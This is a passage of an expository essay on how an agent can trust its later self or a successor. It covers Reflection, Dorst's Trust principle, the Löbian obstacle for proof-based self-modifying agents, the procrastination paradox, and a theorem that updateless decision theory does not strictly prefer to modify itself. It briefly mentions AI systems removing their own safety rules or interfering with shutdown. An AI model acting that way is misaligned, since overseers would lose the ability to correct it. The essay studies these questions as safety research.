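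This assumption matters a great deal when the later agent is the more capable one. A successor that notices things its designer would have missed will depart from the designer's conditional probabilities, and should tend to move closer to the truth. Neth leaves such cases open. The result is therefore a reason against trusting a later self that may blunder, but it has little bearing on whether to trust one that may reason better.

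Neth notes another limit, which Good pointed out in 1974. The argument fails if one person is deciding whether someone else should learn more before choosing. The other person may start from different probabilities, so even flawless updating can lead them to a choice that the first person expects to be worse. Extending the theorem to two people requires a principle that connects their beliefs.

### Reflection

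The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed such a principle in 1984 for a person and their later self. It is called Reflection, and Briggs (2009) states it in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* as

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

Here Cr₀ is the agent's credence now, meaning its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and Cr₁ is its credence later. The agent should believe A to degree r on the supposition that it will later believe A to degree r. If it doesn't know what it will later believe, its present credence should equal the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Bob's beliefs about the cheese were related to Alice's in this way.

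Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book in which the bets are made at different times. Suppose Carla thinks there is an even chance that tomorrow she will be 90 per cent confident of rain at the weekend. But conditional on having that confidence tomorrow, she now gives rain only a 50 per cent chance. A bookmaker pays her £50 today for a ticket that will pay him £100 if it rains, on condition that she refunds him if her confidence tomorrow is not 90 per cent. He also bets her £20 at even odds that it will not be 90 per cent. If he is right, he gets his refund and wins £20. If he is wrong, he loses £20 but sells the ticket back to her for £90, which she then considers a fair price, and so makes £40 on the ticket. Carla loses £20 in either case, whether or not it rains.

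Briggs argues that a loss of this kind need not indicate incoherence. In an example from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take LSQ has no reason to think now that they will be able to fly. They violate Reflection, and a bookmaker could exploit them, but the faulty belief is the one they expect to have later. Briggs calls this self-doubt, and a person can have excellent evidence for it.

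Briggs then proves a qualified version, in which Reflection follows from the laws of probability, given a few idealising assumptions, if the agent is certain that it will update by conditionalisation and only on true evidence. Good's theorem also requires certainty about how the agent will update, so Neth's reasons for modesty count equally against applying Reflection without qualification.

An agent without this certainty can correct for the errors it expects. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess. Persi is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. On the supposition that you will end up certain of heads, your credence in heads now should be 0.9 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95. Briggs writes the general rule as

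Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which the agent expects its later credence of r to be too high. In Persi's case D is 0.05. The rule is a consequence of the probability calculus, so it holds for any coherent agent, but to use it the agent must know roughly how far its later self will err and in which direction.

D is zero for every r when the agent expects the overestimates and underestimates in its later credences to cancel out, which is close to what Arbital calls efficiency. Reflection is therefore compatible with a fallible later self. Briggs treats such cases as lucky coincidences, since the agent obeys Reflection only because it lacks information about how it will go wrong. But a modeller who can't follow a more capable agent's reasoning may normally lack this information.

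### Experts who doubt themselves

Reflection also fails for some experts who make no mistakes, because an expert may be unsure whether its own opinion is the right one. An "expert" here can be anything worth deferring to, including whatever one's present evidence supports, and people are often unsure what their evidence supports.

Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, describes an engineer called Mil who is 70 per cent confident that a plane is safe. Two colleagues with the same evidence have credences of 50 and 90 per cent, and Mil thinks any of the three might have assessed it correctly. Suppose she learns that 70 per cent is what the evidence supports. Reflection implies that she should stay at 70. But she was inclined to doubt the plane's controls and went as high as 70 only out of respect for her more optimistic colleague. She now knows this colleague was wrong, so she should drop to 60.

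Dorst uses results that the economist Dov Samet proved in 1997 to show that the problem is general. In any finite model of a reasoner's evidence where Reflection always holds, the reasoner must be certain that they are never in doubt about how strongly their evidence supports a proposition. Reflection therefore either rules out the uncertainty that Mil has or requires her to be certain of something plainly false.

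*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example of why this happens. There are two possibilities, a and b. The expert's credence in a is 0.7 if a is true and 0.4 if b is true. If you learn that the expert's credence is 0.7, you should therefore be certain of a, but Reflection would have you adopt 0.7. The difference arises because you know the expert's credence and the expert doesn't, not because the expert's opinion is at fault.

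Adam Elga proposed a repair called New Reflection, which says that when you learn the expert's opinion, you should adopt the credence the expert would have if it learned the same thing. This gives the right answer for a and b, but it also permits deference to experts who are reliably wrong. Dorst's example is a clock with one hand that points at one of twelve positions on an unmarked dial. After a quick glimpse, you can place the hand only to within one position either way. If it is at 2, you give equal credence to 1, 2 and 3, so you are two-thirds confident that the number is odd when it is even. At every position, you are likewise two-thirds confident in the wrong answer. New Reflection is satisfied throughout, yet if you had to make an even-money bet on odd or even, you could expect to break even by betting before the glimpse but would lose every time by betting after it.

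Some philosophers accept cases like this, while Dorst takes the absurd result to show that the case must be misdescribed. Either way, Good's theorem does not apply, because the sets of possibilities your evidence could leave open do not form a partition. With the hand at 2, your evidence leaves open 1, 2 and 3, and with the hand at 3, it leaves open 2, 3 and 4, so the sets overlap. Good's assumptions therefore exclude uncertainty about what your evidence is, as well as doubt about how you will respond to it.

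Dorst's own principle, Trust, is weaker than Reflection but strong enough to rule out the clock. In its basic form,

P(A | P*(A) ≥ t) ≥ t,

where P is your present probability and P* is the expert's, whatever it turns out to be. On learning that the expert is at least 80 per cent confident of something, you should be at least 80 per cent confident of it too. The full principle requires the same after you and the expert both learn any further fact. In the clock example, whenever your evidence after the glimpse makes "odd" at least two-thirds likely, the number is even, so Trust fails.

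Trust allows Mil to move away from 70 per cent. If she learns that the evidence supports a credence of at least 70, she can rule out only the pessimist and should become more confident. If she learns that it supports at most 70, she can rule out only the optimist and should drop to about 57. If she learns both, she should be at 60, which Trust permits.

Dorst and colleagues connect this with decisions. On their account, you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather have it made with the expert's opinions than with your own. They call this condition Value. Suppose D is whichever option has the highest expected utility by the expert's probabilities. Value requires that

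E[U(D)] ≥ E[U(o)] for every option o,

where E is the expectation by your own probabilities and U is your own utility function. The left side is what you expect from letting the expert's opinions decide, and the right side is what you expect from picking o yourself. This is the conclusion of Good's theorem, turned into a definition of deference. (Demski and colleagues make a similar assumption about an agent's own future choices, which they call Faith in Joint Argmax.)

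In 2016 Dorst claimed that Trust and Value were equivalent. Dorst and colleagues later found that Trust does not always guarantee Value, and replaced it with a stronger principle, Total Trust, which is equivalent to Value. Total Trust covers estimates of any quantity X as well as probabilities. Under Total Trust, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t.

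With two options, Total Trust implies Value. Let X be the payoff of option one minus the payoff of option two, which in the earlier illustration is either +5 or −1. The expert takes option one whenever its estimate of X is at least 0. By Total Trust, your estimate of X in those cases is also at least 0, so you expect option one to be at least as good as option two. In all other cases the expert takes option two, and the payoff is the same as if you had always taken option two. Letting the expert decide is therefore at least as good as always taking option two. The same argument with the options exchanged shows that it is also at least as good as always taking option one.

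This preserves much of Good's theorem. You don't have to know the expert's opinions or predict its choice, since D identifies the choice only by description. The expert may be unsure of itself, but it still has to choose the option that is best by its own probabilities and your utilities. Total Trust is a condition on what you already believe about the expert. The theorem shows what follows for your decisions if you hold this belief, but gives you no reason to hold it. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and improve them over time, have a self-trust property that is a threshold principle much like Trust.

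Trust can also be limited to a subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. When trust is limited in this way, Value and Reflection can differ even for an expert with no self-doubt. Suppose a forecaster announces a 10, 75 or 90 per cent chance of rain, each equally often. It never rains when she announces 10 per cent, rains 70 per cent of the time when she announces 75, and always rains when she announces 90. Reflection fails for all three forecasts. But when she announces at least 75 per cent, it rains 85 per cent of the time, which meets the threshold, and the other thresholds are met as well. Someone with no other information about the weather should be willing to use her forecasts as they stand to decide any bet on rain, although they could do better by correcting each forecast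 first.

### Copying someone who knows more

Economists have studied deference without using probabilities, starting from a theorem about probabilities that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people have the same prior probabilities and then learn different things. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, so in this sense the two people cannot agree to disagree. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.)

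As Tarbush (2011) recounts in *Agreeing to disagree with generalised decision functions*, Michael Bacharach and Jonathan Cave independently extended the result from probabilities to decisions of any kind. They assumed that people with the same information would make the same decision, and they assumed a version of the sure-thing principle. For example, if you would do the same thing whether you learned that it will rain or that it won't, you should do it when you don't know. Under these assumptions, if two people's decisions are common knowledge, the decisions are the same.

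Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected in 1990 that these assumptions are about decisions that nobody in the model could face. Suppose that Anna looks out of the window every morning, so she always knows whether it is raining. The model has two states, rain and dry. Applying the sure-thing principle requires specifying what she would do if she knew only that it was either raining or dry, but there is no state in which that is all she knows. The other assumption has the same defect, because it requires Anna to have a decision for every set of states that someone else might be unable to tell apart.

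Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree*, avoids this problem by comparing two people in the same state rather than one person across different states. Tarbush (2011), in *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem*, explains the resulting interpersonal sure-thing principle. Suppose I know that you are at least as well informed as I am, whatever it is that you know. If I also know what you have decided to do, I should do the same. A junior doctor may know that a senior colleague has read all the same notes and has seen a scan as well. If she learns that her colleague has decided to operate, she should decide to operate too, without having to know what the scan showed. (Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, calls a closely related principle "follow the knowledgeable".)

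Samet's agreement theorem also requires an "epistemic dummy", someone who knows no more than anybody else in the group. Suppose it is common knowledge that Anna does x, Boris does y and the dummy does z. The dummy knows that Anna is at least as well informed and does x, so by the principle z must be x. The same reasoning applied to Boris shows that z must be y, so x and y are the same. The dummy may be imaginary, but someone with so little information could exist, whereas a version of Anna who hasn't looked out of the window cannot exist in a model where she always looks.

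In this theorem, the less informed person finds out what the other has decided and copies it, so nobody predicts a choice. The theorem is compatible with the Vingean principle, but it is of little use to a designer who has to approve a successor before the successor has decided anything.

The interpersonal principle assumes that the better-informed party is rational. If the senior doctor tends to misread scans, the junior doctor may do better to ignore her decision, for the same reason that Ann may do better not to watch the coin. The two doctors must also want the same things. Everyone in these models is logically omniscient, so two chess players looking at the same board have the same knowledge of the position, even if one is much stronger. The principle therefore gives the weaker player no reason to copy the stronger one in particular.

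Tarbush extends the theorem to people who may hold false beliefs, and finds a worrying consequence. Suppose that, whatever the facts, Anna is certain a coin landed tails and Boris is certain it landed heads. They would naturally bet on different sides. A third person, the dummy, has no idea how the coin landed. Anna and Boris both count as better informed than the dummy, because each has a firm belief and the dummy has none. If all their actions are common belief, which is the counterpart of common knowledge when beliefs can be false, the dummy has to copy both of them. Anna and Boris must then make the same bet, although neither has changed their mind about the coin. The principle is plausible when the other person knows more, but much less so when they are only more certain.

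## Proving in advance that a successor will act well

The theorems about deference start from a belief that the other party is worth following. The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) need a proof instead, because they take only actions that they can prove will meet their goal. They may therefore build a successor only if they can prove that the successor, which follows the same rule, will act well.

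Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012 and another in April 2013. They found that the simplest agent of this kind has trouble approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

### Two arguments for the same successor

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam. Its goal is to keep water from ever going over the top, and a gate setting is safe at a given instrument reading if it keeps the water below the top. The program is considering handing over control to a faster successor, which has two parts. One part suggests a setting and supplies a formal proof that it is safe, and the other checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the successor uses the setting. Otherwise it opens the gates fully, which wastes water but is always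 safe. The proofs are all in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

This design comes from *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), though the proofs in that paper must show that a suggestion is at least as good as a default action. The old program could justify the successor in two ways.

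| Listing the successor's acts | Reasoning about every act |
|---|---|
| At the first reading, the successor opens the gates by a tenth, which is safe. | At every reading, the successor either opens the gates fully or uses a setting that it has proved safe. |
| At the second reading, it opens them by a third, which is safe. | Opening the gates fully is safe at every reading. |
| The same check succeeds for each remaining reading. | Whatever setting the successor proves safe is safe. |
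| So the successor acts safely at every reading. | So the successor acts safely at every reading. |

The argument on the left requires knowing the successor's entire policy. If the dam has 20 instruments and each can show 1,000 values, the old program has to work out the successor's response to 10⁶⁰ possible readings. If it could do this, it would not need to know whether the successor's proofs are reliable, because it would have checked every setting itself. The Vingean principle rules out relying on this argument, and the Löbian obstacle affects the other one.

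In the argument on the right, the successor's acts appear only under "every" and "whatever". The old program can establish the first line by reading the successor's code and the second from facts about the dam. Those two lines alone show only that the successor will use settings it has proved safe, or open the gates fully. To conclude that the water will stay below the top, the old program also needs the third line. If S(r, s) means that setting s is safe at reading r, and □ means "T proves that", this line is

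for every r and s, □S(r, s) → S(r, s).

Human programmers would accept this readily, because they believe that T's theorems are true and can use that belief when they reason about the program. Fallenstein and Soares justify their design this way and would like the agent to be able to justify its successor by the same argument, but the agent may use only what T proves.

If the successor finds a proof that some setting is safe, the old program can easily read the proof and check it in T. The difficulty is in accepting all such proofs before seeing any of them.

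Neither program has to be logically omniscient, since each acts only on proofs it has found. The successor doesn't have to be perfectly rational either. If it suggests foolish settings, it will waste a lot of water, but the dam will be safe. The proof checker, however, must never accept an invalid proof. A reader of the early work on this problem objected that any real theorem prover has some chance of error, and that even a tiny chance would ruin the argument. The objection is correct for an argument that needs certainty, and it is one reason to look for a version that uses probabilities.

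### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if this system proves φ, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves",

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

This applies to any system with a computable list of axioms that can do enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs.

If T could prove the third line of the argument, it could prove □S(r, s) → S(r, s) for each reading and setting. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every setting is safe at every reading, including keeping the gates shut during a flood. If T can also prove that this is unsafe, T is inconsistent. If it can't, the successor may still find the proof of the false claim that this is safe, and keep the gates shut. Restricting the trust to statements about gates doesn't help, because the theorem applies to each statement separately.

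In the best-known case, φ is "0 = 1", and □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about T. If T proves A, it also proves □A. T can prove that whenever A is provable, □A is provable too. And T can prove that if A and A → B are both provable, so is B. The proof also needs a sentence L equivalent to □L → φ ("if T proves L, then φ"). Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referring sentences. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

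1. If L is provable, then □L → φ is provable, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, then □L is provable as well.
3. So if L is provable, φ is provable. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. T proves □φ → φ by assumption, so it proves □L → φ.
5. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. T therefore proves □L and, by step 4, φ.

The failure of trust also appears in *a simple model of the loebstacle*, which describes a sequence of agents that can each continue, quit or explode. Sensible agents would always continue. Each agent searches for proofs in the same system of arithmetic. If an agent considers the option to explode early in its search, it will explode if arithmetic proves that exploding scores well enough. If arithmetic is sound, no such proof exists, but arithmetic can't prove this. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if arithmetic proved that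 even one statement had no proof, it would prove its own consistency. The previous agent therefore can't be sure that continuing is safe.

Limiting the length of proofs to reflect the limited memory and time of real machines doesn't remove the problem by itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that a version of Löb's theorem still holds for reasoners with limited resources.

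### Trusting only weaker systems

Löb's theorem prevents T from proving that everything T proves is true, but T can prove this about a different system. Suppose T proves it about T′, the system the successor will use. Then T can prove every theorem of T′ by checking the proof in T′ and concluding that the theorem is true. T also proves that T′ is consistent, since a contradiction is never true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T′ can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The successor's system is therefore strictly weaker than its parent's.

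One workaround in the 2013 paper leaves this loss in place. In the version Fallenstein and Soares describe, T₀ is ZFC, T₁ is ZFC plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same kind of axioms for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the last successor uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but the limit would still be fixed in advance.

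The last descendant may still run the dam very well, since ZFC is far stronger than most engineering problems require. But it can't use this argument to approve a successor, even one that differs from it only by a small and obviously safe correction.

### Longer chains and the procrastination paradox

A chain of weaker systems can continue forever, just as a number can be halved forever without reaching zero. The 2013 paper includes an infinite sequence of formal systems in which each system can trust the next, called Marcello's waterfall after Marcello Herreshoff.

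The waterfall restores enough trust to create a new problem. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed at some time and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave everything as it is until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons in the same way, and the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. They point out that it requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning and doesn't depend on the details of the agent.

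An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button because it can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so in this case the Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake. A good workaround has to let the agent approve safe successors without letting it put off its task for ever.

In a later construction, each system trusts the next only on statements that a finite calculation would refute if they were false. "The water never goes over the dam" is such a statement in a world that a computer could simulate, because if it is false, running the simulation to the first day the water goes over refutes it. "The button will be pressed at some time" isn't, because no finite period of waiting refutes it. Under this restriction, there is an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements, and an agent can keep approving successors indefinitely.

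Fallenstein and Soares extend this method to an agent that compares long-term plans, provided it gives less and less weight to later times. If each day counts half as much as the day before, everything after the first ten days counts at most 1/512 as much as a perfect first day. If one plan is worse than another overall, a long enough comparison will show it, however good the remaining days might be. The claim "this plan is at least as good" is then of the permitted kind. The agent's values and its model of the world must also be computable. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, adapts a related proof to worlds described by a particular kind of graph of causes and effects, about which the agent can prove some basic facts.

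The 2013 paper also describes model polymorphism, which lets an agent keep the same formal system. The system contains a symbol, K, for an unspecified whole number. If K is above zero and a copy of the agent proves a statement about K, the agent accepts the same statement about K − 1. Suppose the goal is to keep the dam safe for the next K days. If tomorrow's copy proves that an act will keep the dam safe for K days, today's agent can conclude that the act will keep it safe for K − 1 days, which is enough because one of the K days will have passed.

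This method avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, which records discussions at a MIRI workshop, describes a limit on it. The agent trusts a copy's later decisions but not a copy's decision about what to do now. Suppose it faces a difficult calculation and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, finish the calculation and act. The agent can prove that the copy acts only after proving the act safe. It still can't save time by copying that act, because it would have to trust a proof without lowering K. Samet's junior doctor, by contrast, could copy a senior colleague who knew more.

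One reader thought the agent was right to refuse. If it accepted such evidence, a perfect predictor could tell the agent that it was about to take some action. The agent would infer that it must have proved the action safe, and would take it, although nobody had checked that it was safe. The example now specifies that the copy worked out its decision by itself, or at least that any chain of imitation starts with a copy that did.

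Trusting one's past self raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent runs short of memory and writes a theorem in a notebook. A week later it can infer from the notebook that it proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed that the agent act on "T proves φ", or "T proves that T proves φ", and so on, as if each were φ. The agent can then use the notebook, but it still can't rely on a copy's actions or approve a successor, because it can't tell in advance how many layers of "T proves that" will precede the other agent's conclusion.

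The workshop also considered an agent that examines its own program as it would examine a successor's. If it must prove that it will always be safe, and can't, it may decide to shut itself down. A waterfall agent avoids this by replacing itself with a slightly different version, but it must do this every time it looks at its own code. Model polymorphism lets the agent continue without replacing itself. Yudkowsky argued that this passes the test only formally, since the agent trusts its later self only because it is later.

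Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said that their methods show an agent can avoid the obstacle, but that the methods only partly address the underlying puzzle about rationality. They also extended their work to environments that the agent only partly knows, and added what they called a very crude extension to probability and expected utility.

### Replacing proof with probability

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. His argument concerns systems that assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. Such a system can't know its own probabilities exactly. For example, the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 30 per cent" is true if the system gives it 29 per cent and false if the system gives it 30 per cent. A system designed by Christiano and others avoids a contradiction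 by being certain only that the probability is extremely close to 30 per cent.

This small uncertainty breaks the proof of Löb's theorem. In the probabilistic version, "L is at least 99 per cent probable" replaces "T proves L", so L is equivalent to "if L is at least 99 per cent probable, then φ". Step 2 of the original proof inferred that □L is provable from the fact that L is. But if L is exactly 99 per cent probable, the system can't be sure that L reaches 99 per cent, because its estimate of its own probability might be slightly too low. It can be sure only if L is more probable than that, by some margin, however small. If the margin is 0.1 percentage points, the system can prove at step 4 only "if L is at least 99.1 per cent probable, then φ". This is weaker than L, so step 5 fails.

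Armstrong also gave a counterexample, so no other proof of the same result can work. Let φ be a contradiction, and suppose the system can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It assigns a probability near 1 to the negation of φ, so it can prove that φ is not 90 per cent probable. It can therefore prove "If φ is at least 90 per cent probable, then φ", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem applied, the system would also have to prove φ, but it can prove the negation of φ. A purely logical system can't do the same, because it would have to prove that it never proves a contradiction.

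The result removes one reason to think that self-trust is impossible, but does not show that an agent can trust a successor. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which introduced Christiano's system to readers, states that researchers would still need a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system also has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not prove that any agent tiles, which they set out to do with their own expected-utility theorems.

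### Does the obstacle rest on a mistaken demand?

One critic of this research pointed out that people predict their own behaviour well enough despite Löb's theorem, and that software engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs, although no method can do so for every program. Both points are correct. An engineer can often prove that a particular program never opens a gate too far without proving that everything a formal system proves is true. But the obstacle arises when the program chooses its acts by searching for proofs and the engineer can't follow the search in advance. People don't usually trust themselves because of a proof, which suggests that a theory of self-trust needs something other than proof.

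Another critic accepted the mathematics but rejected the definition of trust. The critic argued that an agent acting on its proofs already relies on T without having proved that T is sound, and would waste much time if it insisted on such a proof before every act. It should be able to rely on a successor's proofs in the same way, so a definition of trust under which an agent can't trust itself must be faulty. On this view, the old program at the dam would accept whatever its successor proved, just as it accepts its own results.

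Demski replied that the agent still has to decide whether to build the successor. If it may take only actions it has proved good in T, a habit of relying on T doesn't help, because the habit isn't a premise in any proof. If its designers add a rule that allows it to delegate, it is acting on a stronger system, T plus that rule. It can't prove that this stronger system is sound either, so it can endorse only part of the reasoning it uses.

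The two never agreed, but Demski later conceded that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. He noted that the 2013 paper claims only that Löb's theorem seems to present an obstacle in a naive approach. The critic seems right that trust doesn't have to mean proof. But an agent that trusts without proof is no longer the agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied, and somebody still has to specify when it may delegate.

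Demski himself has lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks that results using probabilities can be strong enough, and that their solutions look less suspicious than the logical workarounds. He also considers maximising expected value a better description of how agents behave. He would rather prove that a whole system has some safety property, and that the property tiles under reasonable assumptions, than require a proof of safety for every act. Researchers could then examine what happens when those assumptions are only roughly true, whereas the dam's old program cannot use a proof that is only roughly valid.

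## Choosing every future response at once

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues attempt the kind of result he came to prefer, one that uses probabilities and applies to a whole system. They call their theorems "mathematical sketches" and hope others will develop them. Demski drafted the paper in 2024 for the ILIAD conference, and his co-authors joined through a mentoring project he ran the following spring, as he explains in *Understanding Trust project update*.

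Trust, as they define it, depends on which changes the trustor could make. You might want to correct a colleague's spelling without wanting to change her goals. Properties also rarely tile alone. Suppose the program at the dam keeps the water down because it checks a proof before it moves the gates. We can't argue that it will keep the water down in future without assuming that it will keep checking proofs, so the checking has to tile too.

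Demski and colleagues have four uses for such theorems in mind:

- AI to AI: if a system would remove its own safety rules when it got the chance, people have to make sure it never gets the chance. A tiling theorem could show that it has no motive to remove them.
- Agent to agent: a theory of rational choice that recommends switching to a different theory is in a sense inconsistent, so tiling is a test that such theories can fail.
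- Human to AI: people considering a design for an AI system can ask whether they would later have reason to wish they had built it differently.
- AI to human: a system that trusts people's decisions has no motive to interfere when they try to modify it or shut it down.

Causal decision theory, which recommends the action that will cause the best results, fails the agent-to-agent test. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers an agent a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both, because its choice can no longer affect what they contain. But if the agent learns of the game before the predictor examines the agent, it will want to rewrite itself to take only the closed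 box. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), it would turn itself into an agent that from then on considers only what it could have caused at the moment of rewriting. The new agent takes only the closed box if the predictor examined it after that moment, but still takes both if the predictor examined it earlier.

### Counterfactual mugging

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. An agent that follows UDT should therefore not need to bind itself in advance.

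The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies. In the version Demski and colleagues use, Omega tosses a fair coin and asks you for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10.

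If you pay, you lose $10 and get nothing for it. Causal decision theory therefore recommends refusing. So does evidential decision theory, which favours the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45,

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. UDT evaluates the choice from that earlier standpoint and pays. Someone who had known about the game in advance and meant to profit from it could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if they refused, as Nesov points out. UDT pays without the contract.

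One reader objected that the coin has already landed, so the chance of a reward is gone, which Nesov had already conceded. Another replied that before the toss you would want to be the sort of person who pays, and that this means paying when Omega asks. They disagree about whether a good reason to have a disposition is also a good reason to act on it when doing so costs you money. Paying looks more sensible in a symmetrical version, where Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $100 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. People who would pay either way end up $90 richer, while people who refuse get nothing.

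Whether UDT recommends paying Omega depends on the agent's prior, meaning its starting beliefs. A third reader invented No-mega, who gives money only to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that No-mega also gives $100, and that you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 100p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent.

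An agent that settles its policy in advance can still respond to what it learns. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* emphasises that such an agent may plan to make a later action depend on later information if its prior favours doing so.

### Policies that change themselves

Dai's first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. He had assumed that the best overall policy would follow from this, but then found an apparent counterexample, in a passage that *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* quotes. His second version, UDT 1.1, compares complete policies:

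π* = argmax E(u | π* = π), over all policies π.

Here π* is the policy the agent adopts, u is its utility and E is the expectation by its prior. The condition "π* = π" represents the agent's supposition "my policy is π". (The formula defines π* in terms of itself, but this is manageable, because a programmer can write a program that has access to a description of its own code.)

To prove theorems about self-modification, Demski and colleagues must define how it affects a policy. They label some of the agent's actions self-modifying. Each of these actions forces particular responses, meaning that it fixes what the agent will do if it makes certain observations. Each also has a harmless double that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to, and no observer could tell the difference.

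Any policy π then has an effective policy, eff(π). To construct it, one replaces a self-modifying action in π with its double, writes the responses the action would have forced directly into the policy, and repeats this until no self-modifying actions are left. An agent that follows eff(π) behaves outwardly just like one that follows π, but never alters itself.

For example, suppose Omega announces the game before it tosses the coin and makes its prediction after the toss. At the announcement, the agent can wait, rewire itself so that it will pay if asked, or pretend to rewire itself. If the coin lands heads, it can pay or refuse. Assume that by then it doesn't remember what it did at the announcement, since different memories would count as different observations. The agent then has two observations to plan for and six possible policies.

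| At the announcement | When asked | Effective policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Pay | Wait, pay | $45 |
| Wait | Refuse | Wait, refuse | $0 |
| Pretend | Pay | Pretend, pay | $45 |
| Pretend | Refuse | Pretend, refuse | $0 |
| Rewire | Pay | Pretend, pay | $45 |
| Rewire | Refuse | Pretend, pay | $45 |

In the last row, the policy's own entry is "refuse", but the rewiring overrides it and the agent pays.

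An agent that follows causal decision theory expects to refuse when Omega asks. It therefore values waiting at $0 and rewiring itself at $45, and strictly prefers to rewire. In terms of trust, the agent at the announcement doesn't trust its later self. An agent that follows UDT 1.1 finds four policies worth $45, two of which involve no rewiring, so it doesn't need to change itself.

This treatment of self-modification makes several simplifying assumptions. The construction of eff(π) has to end and give the same result whichever action is replaced first, which excludes endless chains of modifications and pairs of modifications that overwrite each other. Modifications always succeed, and their effects can't depend on the rest of the policy. A real agent would edit its code and have to work out which responses the edit had changed. In a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, Demski drops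 the separate class of self-modifying actions and instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs one assumption, which Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness. It states that the value of a policy depends only on its effective behaviour:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π* = π₁) = E(u | π* = π₂).

A world that punishes agents for walking east is fair in this sense, because an agent can walk in another direction, but a world that punishes agents for being written in C++ is unfair. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since an unfair world could punish agents for staying as they are. If Omega could detect real rewiring and paid a $50 bonus for it, rewiring would be worth $95 and pretending to rewire only $45. UDT 1.1 would then correctly choose to rewire itself.

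Under Policy Fairness, outcomes can depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never arise. Counterfactual mugging requires this, because the payment after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* uses the same standard of fairness for such theories, letting the payoff depend on the agent's behaviour given any input. Counterfactual mugging would be unfair under a stricter standard that let the payoff depend only on how the agent responds to inputs it actually receives.

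An earlier theorem, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), similarly assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on its self-modifications. Designers could instead make the agent dislike all self-modification, but this would also discourage useful changes, such as ones that save computing time without affecting behaviour. Under Policy Fairness, saving time doesn't make a policy more valuable either, because policies that lead to the same actions have the same value, however much thinking each requires.

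Theorem 1 states that, given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. The proof takes four steps.

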